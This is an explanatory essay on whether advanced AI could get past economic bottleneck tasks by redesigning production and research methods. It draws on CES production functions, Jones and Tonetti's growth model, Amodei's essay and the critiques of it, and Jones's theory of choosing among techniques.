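# Whether advanced AI can route around bottleneck tasks by redesigning production and research

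## What a bottleneck task is and what it means to route around one

A bottleneck task, which economists also call a weak link, limits total output however much the other tasks improve. The idea matters for forecasts about advanced AI because AI could make thinking very plentiful, while most production and research also need materials, machines, experiments, permissions and time. The economist Charles Jones gives the example of the desktop computer in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People now have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

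AI developers tend to expect very fast growth from AI, while economists tend to expect much less. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of that gap to weak links, the slow tasks that limit total output. One reply is that production methods can change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a growth model with a fixed list of tasks, and Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects to that assumption. Capable AI would route around a bottleneck if it found ways to make things or do research that need the slow task less or not at all, so that the task no longer sets the limit.

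### Three responses to a slow step

Breadmaking is one example. *Production methods*, from the Federation of Bakers, the trade body for large British bakeries, describes the traditional method. Bakers mix flour, water, yeast and salt and leave the dough to ferment for up to three hours, while it turns from a short, dense mass into an elastic one. Then they divide it, let it rise again (called proving), bake it and cool it. The long fermentation is a serious obstacle for a factory that has to make thousands of loaves an hour.

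The bakery can try to speed up the slow step. Fermentation time depends largely on the amount of yeast and the temperature of the dough, so adding yeast or warming the dough can shorten it somewhat. When people perform the slow step, the usual way to speed it up is automation, in which a machine takes over an existing task and the list of tasks stays the same, as when a mechanical mixer replaces kneading by hand. Automation does little to shorten the dough's rest, because yeast and enzymes do that work rather than a baker.

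The bakery can also keep the same technique and use more of its other inputs, which is substitution. It can buy more containers and floor space and start a new batch every few minutes, so many batches rest at once. The bakery then produces more loaves per hour, though each loaf takes as long as before. Adding ovens without adding containers would not increase output.

The remaining response is redesign, which means switching to a technique that needs less of the slow step or none of it. A technique is a particular way of producing something, with its own tasks and mix of inputs. Scientists at a baking research association in Chorleywood, England, did this in 1961. *Chorleywood Bread Process* (Tucker, 2019) explains that their mixer works the dough so hard that it develops in about three minutes, using roughly 11 watt-hours of energy per kilogram, and doesn't need the long rest called bulk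 fermentation afterwards. Frazier, Daniels and Russell Eggitt, in *Rheology and the Continuous Breadmaking Process*, say that eliminating bulk fermentation is the common aim of modern continuous breadmaking.

The new technique requires ascorbic acid and a little fat or emulsifier. According to the Real Bread Campaign, a British group that promotes additive-free bread, it also requires extra yeast, and large volumes of chilled water because the intense mixing heats the dough. The other steps did not change, and a modern plant still takes around four hours from flour to sliced loaf. On the Federation of Bakers' figures, the step that took up to three hours became about sixty times faster, while the whole process went from at most about seven hours to about four. Proving, baking and cooling now take up nearly all of the time.

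### The output ceiling

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines it as the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is zero, people buy the inputs in the same ratio whatever their prices, as they do with left and right shoes.

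The standard formula that uses σ is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which Kenneth Arrow and three co-authors introduced in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts. With two inputs, K and L, it is

$$Y=\left[\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

Here Y is output, α is a share between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of K, and ρ is another way of expressing σ, negative exactly when σ is below 1. For this question, L is cognitive labour, meaning thinking work by people or AI systems, and K is whatever AI cannot supply.

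Now hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. If ρ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ is the same as $1/L^{|\rho|}$, which shrinks towards zero as L grows. The second term drops out of the bracket, and output approaches

$$Y_{\max}=\alpha^{1/\rho}K$$

This is the output ceiling, which is finite and does not rise with L. If ρ is positive, $L^{\rho}$ grows without limit as L increases, and so does output. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes $K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, the Cobb-Douglas case, which also has no ceiling.

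With equal shares (α = 0.5) and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2KL/(K + L). One unit of each input gives an output of 1. If K stays at one unit, doubling L raises output to 1.33, ten times as much L gives 1.82, and a hundred times as much gives 1.98. Output approaches 2 as L grows without limit, so even an unlimited supply of thinking can only double output.

The answer depends heavily on σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists ceilings for several values of σ, again with equal shares. The table below compares some of these ceilings with the output the same formula gives when L increases a thousandfold.

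| σ | ρ | Output with 1,000 times as much L | Output ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | none |

Raising σ from 0.83 to 0.91 raises the ceiling from 32 to 1,024, but it raises output after a thousandfold increase in L only from 10 to 18. A ceiling can therefore be so far above current output that it doesn't matter for a long time.

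The three responses change different parts of the formula. Doing the scarce step twice as fast works like doubling K, which doubles the ceiling. Substitution adds L, which moves output towards the ceiling but never past it. Redesign replaces the curve, because a new technique can have a smaller α, a higher σ, or both. With σ = 0.5 the ceiling is K/α, so a technique that cuts the weight of the scarce input from 0.5 to 0.05 lifts the ceiling from 2 to 20. Trammell and Korinek note in a footnote that the substitution parameter may change over time for reasons unrelated to the quantities of the inputs. They still think a constant σ below 1 is a sensible starting point, because economists have repeatedly estimated σ to be below 1 for capital and labour.

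### Amodei's thesis

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made the case for routing around bottlenecks. The essay covers the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body of its own but could direct people and laboratory equipment. Amodei considers the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much being smarter helps with a particular task and how soon. These returns can be low when something else is scarce, just as an air force short of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. He rejects both the view that powerful AI would transform the world within days and the view that it would add very little.

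He names five factors that limit what extra intelligence can do:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond and many experiments must follow one another, so a large project may have a time floor, a shortest possible duration however much thinking goes into it.
- Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
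- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power extends predictions only slightly.
- Human constraints such as laws, habits and the behaviour of governments slow down technologies that work, and his examples include nuclear power and supersonic flight.
- Physical laws put bounds on the speed of travel, on the number of reliable transistors per square centimetre and on the energy that computation needs.

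Amodei then argues that a constraint that is hard in the short run may give way later, once AI has had time to work on the constraint itself. AI might develop ways to learn in vitro (in cells or tissue outside the body) what now takes experiments on live animals. It might also help to build a bigger particle accelerator, or improve the science so that human trials become cheaper or less necessary. In his view, intelligence is at first "heavily bottlenecked by the other factors of production", but over time it increasingly routes around them. He does not expect the other factors ever to disappear completely, and he regards physical laws as absolute.

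Only some of this is redesign in the strict sense. An in vitro method that replaces animal experiments qualifies, but a bigger accelerator supplies more of the scarce input. Amodei's best evidence comes from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. For instance, biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that it could serve as a general gene editor. That is decent evidence that ideas have sometimes been the scarce input, but much weaker evidence for the factor of ten, which is Amodei's own judgement based on discoveries that worked out.

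Some readers think Amodei concedes too much. In the comments on his essay at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that most of these bottlenecks are unavoidable when AI would apply many times more intellectual labour than civilisation has ever spent on any topic. Another grants that experiments may remain necessary, but expects human-like robots to run them at least ten times as fast as people can.

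### Limits that no technique removes

Sceptics accept that techniques change, but they argue that some limits come from the goal itself or from the world, and that new techniques leave those limits unchanged.

Amodei gives an example of a limit in the goal. He thinks AI might help double the human lifespan within the five to ten years he considers, and concedes in a footnote that nobody may know it by then. Biological markers could give early hints, but proving that people live twice as long requires some people to live that long, and no laboratory method shortens the wait. Live entertainment, which Trammell and Korinek mention as a classic case of slow productivity growth, is similar because the audience is paying for the performers' time, and a recording, however cheap, is a different product.

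In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, the writer Kevin Kelly argues against the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems, which he calls "thinkism." Reasoning over the existing literature cannot reveal how cells age, he says, because the necessary data do not exist yet, and experiments on living things take days, months or years to produce them. Thinking faster does not speed up a cell's metabolism, and physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider. Simulation would not remove the delay, he adds, because a computer model can run fast but researchers have to test it against the real system, which runs at its own pace. Kelly agrees that AI would accelerate science but denies that the results would be instant.

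This argument has had mixed support from events since 2008. Kelly ridicules a scenario in which an AI cracks the protein-folding problem in a few hours. An AI system, AlphaFold, has since learned to predict protein structures well enough to win its creators a Nobel Prize, and it has replaced a great deal of slow laboratory work. But it could do so only after laboratories had spent decades determining enough structures by experiment for it to learn from.

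Institutions also impose limits. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he considers human imperfections and existing legal and institutional constraints more binding than Amodei does. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They hold that many limits on the power of AI systems lie outside those systems, and that this would and should remain true even if AI improved itself. If people want a human to approve certain decisions, the approval is part of the goal, so a technique that skipped it would not be an improvement by their standards.

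A rough way to sort these cases is to describe the goal without mentioning the method, then check whether the description still includes the slow step. Someone who wants soft sliced bread has not asked for the dough to rest for three hours, though someone who wants a classic French baguette may have. Tucker reports that bakers in France use the Chorleywood process for some stick loaves, but not for the classic baguette.

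### How fast new techniques would have to arrive

Both camps accept that new techniques can overcome some bottlenecks but never others. For those that can be overcome, which camp is right depends on how fast new techniques arrive compared with how fast AI becomes abundant.

In the earlier example, with σ = 0.5 and a very large supply of L, output sits just under its ceiling of K/α, and more L adds almost nothing. Output can then grow only as fast as the ceiling rises, either because K grows or because new techniques lower α. If K is fixed and redesign halves α every twenty years, output grows by about 3.5% a year, however fast the number of AI systems increases. If redesign halves α every two years, output grows by about 41% a year. If the goal itself requires some minimum of K, α cannot fall below the matching value, and growth from this source stops once α reaches it.

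Guesses about the pace vary widely. Forethought, writing about AI research, suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise the work around abundant cognitive labour in days or weeks, where people would need years or decades. That is plausible to the extent that finding a new technique consists of thinking. At Chorleywood, the scientists also ran many experiments on different levels of vacuum in the mixer, and the use of pressure at the start of mixing came more than twenty years after the original process. An in vitro method meant to replace animal experiments is even harder to establish by thinking alone, because researchers will want to see that its results agree with those of animal experiments before they rely on it.

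## Growth models in which the list of tasks is fixed

Jones and Tonetti have made one of the most detailed attempts to calculate how long bottleneck tasks will hold back growth. In their model, machines take over more and more tasks and keep getting better at them, but nobody ever finds a way to do without a task. Their slow-growth results therefore leave out redesign in the strict sense, and it matters how much this omission affects the results.

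### Where the approach comes from

The approach goes back to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019), which treated AI as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation. The paper built on a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which labour performs each task until someone automates it and capital performs it afterwards. The tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas form (σ = 1). Output per person grows in the long run at g/(1 − α), where g is the growth rate of general productivity and α is the weight of the automated tasks. With g at 1%, raising α from one third to two thirds doubles growth from 1.5% to 3%.

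Contrary to that prediction, growth rates and capital's share of income stayed roughly constant over most of the twentieth century while automation continued. Aghion and colleagues explained this with Baumol's cost disease. William Baumol observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while slow sectors expand. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". When σ between tasks is below 1, growth can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete, and the same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

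### The model step by step

Jones and Tonetti's production function is the CES formula with a continuous range of tasks in place of two inputs. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$Y=Z\left(\int_0^1 \alpha_i\,Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},\qquad Y_i=m_iK_i+h_iL_i$$

Here $Y_i$ is the amount of task i that gets done, $\alpha_i$ is its weight, and Z covers other sources of productivity, such as better quality. A unit of capital does $m_i$ units of the task and a unit of labour does $h_i$. Jones and Tonetti set σ between tasks below 1, but within a task capital and labour are perfect substitutes, so firms use whichever is cheaper.

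Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and does 10 units of a task in that time, so each unit costs $3. A machine that costs $12 an hour and does 3 units is too expensive because each unit costs $4. When a better machine does 4 units for the same $12, the unit cost falls to $3 and the firm is about to switch. Switching at that point adds nothing to productivity because both methods cost the same. The gain comes later, since machines keep improving much faster than people do.

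How much could a huge improvement in some of the tasks achieve? If tasks that account for a share s of GDP become unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Jones and Tonetti apply this to software, which they put at about 2% of GDP, and to all cognitive tasks, which they put at a third of GDP. The table gives the increase in GDP for four values of σ.

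| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of GDP | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| All cognitive tasks | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |

(The March 2026 draft gives 18% for cognitive tasks at σ = 0.3, but the formula gives 19%.) The figures for cognitive tasks look small partly because the calculation holds the amount of every other task constant, as if displaced workers stopped working. If they all moved to the remaining human tasks and did them as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%.

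### What the model finds in the past

Jones and Tonetti use the model to estimate how much of past growth came from automation. Total factor productivity, or output relative to the capital and labour used to produce it, grew by 1.2% a year in American private business between 1950 and 2023. They divide this growth into a baseline, which includes people getting better at their tasks, and an extra gain from machines improving faster than people. The extra gain applies only to the tasks that machines perform, so they weight it by capital's share of income, which averaged 0.35. In the March draft, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and the baseline was at most −0.1% a year. Multiplying 0.35 by 3.6 and subtracting 0.1 gives roughly 1.2%.

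Next they imagine that firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while the machines already in use improved as fast as they really did. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but the other tasks would have limited output. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of the actual 42%, so further improvements in machines would hardly have raised output. Most growth therefore came from moving tasks to fast-improving machines. If automation had instead stopped in 1987, retail, software and motor vehicles would each have lost at least half of their later productivity growth, but computers would have lost only 20%.

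The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. To measure automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, the automated share in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the baseline rises to as much as 1.1% a year, nearly all of actual productivity growth. The loss from freezing automation also depends on σ. It is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5, where productivity would have fallen.

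The main result has also changed between versions. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti said that freezing automation would have removed "essentially all" productivity growth, and they warned that the ChatGPT estimates were the main weakness in their results. Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a talk the two gave in February, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

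### Two simulations of the future

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output funds research, which produces ideas that make machines better at every task. Firms then automate more tasks, output rises, and research gets more funding. This feedback speeds up growth, while the tasks that people still perform slow it down. The March draft includes two simulations, both starting in 2020 with σ = 0.3.

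In the slower scenario, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. Growth rises from 2.0% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

The faster simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, reaches 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always perform some essential tasks. An infinite income means the model no longer describes anything real. The starting rate is already about twice actual American growth, so the simulation is better read as an extreme case than as a forecast.

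Each simulation also has three versions, which differ in how automation ends. Machines eventually perform every task, people keep a small set forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If people keep 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the slower simulation, though, the three paths are almost indistinguishable for 75 years, because so many tasks besides the last few have yet to be automated.

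Jones says in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links. According to the author's note, he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid employee of Anthropic, which first approached him after he had finished the article.

### Which σ goes with which result

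Later accounts of the paper give different numbers. In July 2026 Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reported a σ of 0.2 and growth reaching 13% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law Everywhere". The National Bureau of Economic Research published a new version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), on 23 November.

That version still seems to use the lower value of σ, 0.2. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, published the next day, quotes two results from a recent working paper by Jones and Tonetti. A tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1% of GDP raises output by less than 1%, while a tenfold loss in the same tasks cuts output by 68% on impact. The 68% loss matches the CES formula with σ at 0.2, whereas a σ of 0.3 would give a loss of 39%.

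The 87% loss from freezing automation, the 2.5% growth in 2075 and the 9.6% growth in 2040 are results for σ = 0.3, while the 13% growth is for σ = 0.2. A lower σ makes bottlenecks worse, which by itself should slow growth, so the faster growth at σ = 0.2 must come from other changes in the calibration. The loss from freezing automation should be smaller at σ = 0.2, between 57% and 87% on the March draft's inputs.

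### The evidence for a low σ

Some of the evidence comes from studies of how easily capital and labour replace each other. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of these studies that supports a mean of 0.3, and newer papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They treat these figures as an upper limit on σ between tasks. When wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as adjust how much of each task they do, so capital and labour look more interchangeable than tasks do. This reasoning is sound for their model, but the broader measure may be more useful for studying redesign because it includes some of the ways firms change their methods. Its value can also depend on how much time firms had to make those changes.

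Their other evidence is the share of private business income that goes to computers, which is small and falling even though computing power has grown enormously. The share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0%. This decline is consistent with a σ below 1. If computing could easily replace other inputs, cheaper computing should have led businesses to use so much more of it that its share rose.

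Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) considers what someone in 1970 would have predicted after learning how cheap computing was about to become. American growth stayed near 2%, although many people might have expected most workers to become obsolete. This is a good reason to doubt that a plentiful input must transform the economy, even one as useful as computing.

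But the falling share does not show that σ is as low as 0.2 or 0.3. Suppose effective computing relative to output has risen a thousandfold since 2000. If computers had kept the same tasks and σ were 0.3, their share of income would have shrunk to a ten-millionth of its former size. It actually fell by about 30%, which corresponds to an overall elasticity of about 0.95. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference because machines in it also take over new tasks, which raises their share. The observed fall is therefore compatible with a very low σ and rapid expansion into new tasks, or with a σ near 1 and little expansion. The share also does not show whether computers took over an existing task or allowed a business to reorganise and drop it.

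The figure is also hard to apply to AI because, in Jones's desktop computer example, a person still made the decisions, and AI can increasingly make those too. The history of the computer share is therefore better evidence about AI as a tool than about AI as a replacement for the person using it.

### A task can become cheap but never disappears

Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that some current tasks, such as repairing a computer, did not always exist, but their model assumes a fixed list of tasks that people have always done. A new method enters the model as a new "procedure" for one of these tasks. Their example is tilling the soil, which farmers did first by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now do with a GPS-guided tractor. Firms choose the cheapest procedure, so a new procedure is mathematically equivalent to higher productivity in an old task.

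They fix the list of tasks for two reasons. First, when tasks are complements, adding one can easily reduce output, because it creates another possible weak link. Second, they explored a larger model in which people invent new kinds of goods that require new tasks. It was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions, so they left it for future research. These are reasonable grounds for keeping a growth model simple, but they concern only adding tasks. Removing a task has the opposite effect when σ is below 1, and Jones had already modelled the choice among production techniques in a 2005 paper.

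Tilling is an awkward example of a permanent task, because many farmers have stopped doing it rather than found a faster way to do it. In no-till farming, they plant seed directly into undisturbed ground and usually control weeds with herbicide. The list of tasks could stay fixed if tilling were renamed "prepare the ground", since no-till farming would then be another way to do the same task. A broad enough description can cover almost any redesign, but measuring how productive machines are at such a task then requires knowing which redesigns will be developed.

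Other tasks cannot be removed. Neely describes a failure at Delta Air Lines on the Sunday before Thanksgiving 2026, when the automated system that calculates aircraft weight and balance stopped working. Crews could not safely skip the calculation, so they used slower manual workarounds, and more than 1,000 flights left late.

The production function can represent a dropped task. If productivity in a task becomes infinite, that task's term in the formula goes to zero, which has the same effect as removing the task from the list. But Jones and Tonetti restrict how productivity can change. A single stock of ideas improves machines at every task in the same proportion, and a fixed ranking orders tasks from those that suit machines best to those that suit them worst. People keep doing the lowest-ranked tasks longest. Neither simulation includes the sudden jump in productivity that would represent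 a new technique making one of those tasks unnecessary.

Such a jump could be large. In the simplified case in their appendix, people are equally productive at every task. Suppose also that machines already do the automated tasks in unlimited quantity, while people must do the remaining 5%. If redesign eliminated four fifths of these human tasks and the workers moved to the rest, output would rise about tenfold at σ = 0.3. This would be a one-time increase rather than a permanently higher growth rate, and any new tasks that the redesign required would reduce it. Still, a model in which automation is the only way to deal with the last human tasks can leave out a large gain.

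The historical data have the same gap. In the prompt they print, which is for the car industry, Jones and Tonetti ask ChatGPT for tasks that workers performed in 1950 and that the industry still performs today. The data therefore omit any task that carmakers dropped or added in between. Any growth from dropping human tasks should appear mostly in the baseline. At ChatGPT's automation rate, the baseline is about zero, which suggests that redesign contributed little. At half that rate, the baseline accounts for nearly all productivity growth, so the exercise cannot show how much past growth came from redesign.

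### Which objections concern redesign

In the January draft, output in 2040 was only 4% above trend. Coey's reply proposes several changes to the model, and the one closest to redesign concerns the direction of innovation. Coey objects that researchers in the model never concentrate on the bottleneck task, because a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in a fixed pattern. In reality, the rewards for removing a bottleneck would be enormous and would grow as everything else became cheaper. Researchers could respond with a better machine for the task or with a technique that avoids it.

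The objection is right about the model, but it proves less about the future than it may seem to. Companies have always had reason to work on their most expensive steps, and Jones and Tonetti themselves assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first. The historical pattern they fit the model to already includes the effects of this effort. For growth to be much faster, AI would have to make the search for ways around bottlenecks more productive than when people did it, and stronger incentives alone would not guarantee that.

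Jones and Tonetti estimate some "structural" parameters from past data, take others from the literature, and assume that all of them stay the same in the future. Two of them describe how much new knowledge research spending produces and how much existing knowledge helps or hinders further discovery. Coey argues that AI could change both by helping scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better hypotheses. Coey does not extend the argument to σ, but it applies there too. If σ partly reflects how quickly people think of new techniques, a value from a period when people did all the thinking may be too low for a period when AI does much of it. How far σ would rise is an open question, and Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

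The rest of Coey's list has less to do with redesign. Adding AI systems as a separate stock of digital workers would represent automation. If people and machines could perform a bottleneck task jointly, better machines could speed up the human part. A separate stock of AI ideas would let the model include AI that improves itself, which could make everything else happen sooner.

McCluskey also notices that the list of tasks is fixed, but his main disagreement with Jones is about dates. He expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. His evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete and similar trends on other benchmarks. He thinks the pattern will extend to physical work, and observes that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of AI's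 recent progress. He says their model should produce growth close to what he expects if it used his assumptions about automation. His objection therefore depends on his forecast for robots and has little to do with redesign. The benchmarks are strong evidence about cognitive work but much weaker evidence about how soon factories can build capable robots in large numbers.

McCluskey comes closer to redesign when he doubts that growth requires the tasks that might resist automation, such as caring for dementia patients or playing professional sport. In Jones and Tonetti's formula every task is essential, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers eventually limits steel output. McCluskey is surely right that steelmaking can expand without more kindergarten teachers. But GDP also measures what people value, and if they still want human teachers and carers, those services will take a growing share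 of spending, as Baumol observed.

McCluskey also argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link, yet he expects other weak links, such as energy, to remain after 2030. If so, σ still matters, because it determines how far an energy shortage holds back the rest of the economy. Jones and Tonetti's model has no such shortage, because capital can move to any task and only saving limits how much capital the economy can build. Output therefore explodes once machines perform every task. The model also leaves out delays that automation can't shorten, such as the three weeks a cell culture might need to grow.

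## How choosing among techniques raises substitutability

Jones and Tonetti's model has a fixed list of tasks, but Jones had earlier studied firms that can switch production techniques. *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change* (Jones 2004; journal version 2005) shows that two inputs can be poor substitutes within every technique and still be fairly good substitutes for a firm that can choose among many techniques. This amounts to a theory of redesign, and it is simple enough to quantify.

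### One technique and many

Growiec (2006), in *A New Class of Production Functions*, gives the example of a transport company choosing its trucks. A company with plenty of capital and few drivers should run large, heavy trucks, so that each driver moves a lot of freight, while one with plenty of drivers and little capital should run small, fast trucks. A company that already owns large trucks gains little from hiring more drivers, because each truck has only one driver's seat. It gains more if it can exchange the large trucks for a larger number of small ones.

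Jones describes each technique by two numbers, a and b, in what he calls a local production function:

$$Y=F(bK,\,aL)$$

Here a is the productivity of a unit of labour under that technique and b that of a unit of capital. For the question about AI, L again stands for cognitive labour and K for whatever AI cannot supply. Jones assumes that σ is below 1 within a technique because a technique, like a recipe, suits one mix of inputs. Once bK equals aL, adding more of either input alone increases output little. In the extreme case, which economists call Leontief, output is the smaller of bK and aL.

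The global production function gives the most a firm can produce from each combination of K and L when it can use any technique it knows or divide its inputs between two. On a graph, it is the outer edge of all the local curves, and it can bend much less than any one of them. Its σ depends on which techniques people have discovered, so a measured σ partly reflects past inventions.

The idea that scarcity leads to new methods is much older. *Appropriate Technology and the Labour Share* (León-Ledesma and Satchi, 2015) mentions a line of research, inspired by a 1932 book by John Hicks, in which firms respond to a change in input prices with innovations that save on the expensive input. Jones leaves this incentive out. In his model, researchers search in no particular direction, and firms then choose among the techniques discovered.

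### From a menu to the Cobb-Douglas formula

Suppose that research has produced a menu of techniques on which a higher a comes at the cost of a lower b:

$$b=N\,a^{-\eta}$$

N is the total amount of research so far, and η is the rate of exchange between labour and capital productivity. A technique with 1% higher labour productivity has about η% lower capital productivity. A higher N improves every available technique.

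Each technique suits the capital-labour ratio k = K/L at which bK equals aL, so k = a/b. Replacing b with the menu formula gives

$$k=\frac{a^{1+\eta}}{N}\quad\text{and therefore}\quad a=(Nk)^{\frac{1}{1+\eta}}$$

If we choose units so that F(1,1) = 1, a technique used at its own ratio produces a units of output per unit of labour. A firm that always picks the technique suited to its inputs therefore produces $(Nk)^{1/(1+\eta)}$ per unit of labour. Multiplying by L gives the global production function:

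$$Y=N^{\alpha}K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+\eta}$$

This is the Cobb-Douglas formula, with σ = 1 and no output ceiling. The σ of the individual techniques does not appear in it, so each of them could have a σ of 0.3, or even of zero. (If the techniques are CES, the formula is exact when the weight of capital in each of them is also α. With another weight, output is proportional to it.)

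### A thousand times as much labour

Suppose capital's share of income is one third, which means η = 2, and σ within each technique is 0.3, an illustrative value. Suppose also that AI raises the supply of labour a thousandfold while capital stays fixed.

If the firm keeps its original technique, output approaches the ceiling

$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}=3^{3/7}\approx 1.6$$

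times its starting level, and ten times as much labour is already enough to get almost all of that. With the full menu, output rises by a factor of $1000^{2/3}$, which is 100.

That hundredfold gain requires an unusual technique. Under the menu formula, a falls to a tenth of its old value and b rises to 100 times its old value, so the firm uses labour very wastefully but gets a hundred times as much output from the same buildings, machines or laboratory equipment. This may be possible for some kinds of production, but the menu assumes that such a technique exists.

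Suppose instead that the menu ends at the technique suited to ten times the original ratio of labour to capital. That technique produces about 4.6 times as much per unit of capital as the original one. When labour grows further, the firm has no better technique, so output can rise only by another factor of 1.6, the limit for a single technique, to about 7.4 times its starting level. The table compares this case with a menu that extends ten times further and with the full menu.

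| Techniques available | Output with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original technique only | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Menu ends at 10 times the original labour-capital ratio | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Menu ends at 100 times the original ratio | 4.6 | 21.5 | 34.4 |
| Full menu | 4.6 | 21.5 | 100 |

An economist who had only seen labour rise tenfold (the first column) could not tell the last three rows apart, because all three fit σ = 1 over that range. Once labour has risen a thousandfold, their values differ by a factor of more than 13.

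Fitting a single CES formula to only the starting point and the end point would give σ = 0.66 for the shorter menu and 0.84 for the longer one. Neither number describes the technology at any point, because substitution is easy (σ = 1) until the menu runs out and hard (σ = 0.3) after that.

### Techniques found by chance

Is there any reason to expect a menu of this shape? Jones derives it from a model of research in which each project yields one new technique on average. The a and b of a new technique are random draws from two separate Pareto distributions. For values above some minimum,

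$$\Pr(a_i>a)\propto a^{-\kappa_L},\qquad \Pr(b_i>b)\propto b^{-\kappa_K}$$

where a smaller κ means that very good draws are more common. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a new record beats the old one by at least 5% is the same however high the old record was. Jones compares incomes, which behave roughly like this at the top, with heights, which do not, since nobody is ten feet tall.

If the techniques are Leontief, a technique produces more than some amount y only if b is above y/K and a is above y/L. The two draws are independent, so the probability of this is the product of two Pareto terms:

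$$\Pr(Y_i>y)\propto K^{\kappa_K}L^{\kappa_L}\,y^{-(\kappa_K+\kappa_L)}$$

The firm uses the best technique found in N projects, and its expected output is proportional to

$$\left(N K^{\kappa_K}L^{\kappa_L}\right)^{\frac{1}{\kappa_K+\kappa_L}}$$

This is again Cobb-Douglas, and capital's share is $\kappa_K/(\kappa_K+\kappa_L)$. The derivation assumes Leontief techniques, the use of only one technique at a time, and two draws that are both Pareto and independent of each other. (The two exponents must also add up to more than 1, or expected output is infinite.)

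Hendrik Houthakker had already connected Pareto distributions with the Cobb-Douglas formula in a 1955–56 paper by adding up firms. Each of his firms has fixed proportions and limited capacity, so an industry can grow only by bringing in less efficient firms. Growiec (2008), in *Production functions and distributions of unit factor productivities*, points out that Houthakker's firms cannot choose a technique and can only stop producing. In Jones's model, a firm can use its best technique for everything it makes, because an idea does not wear out with use.

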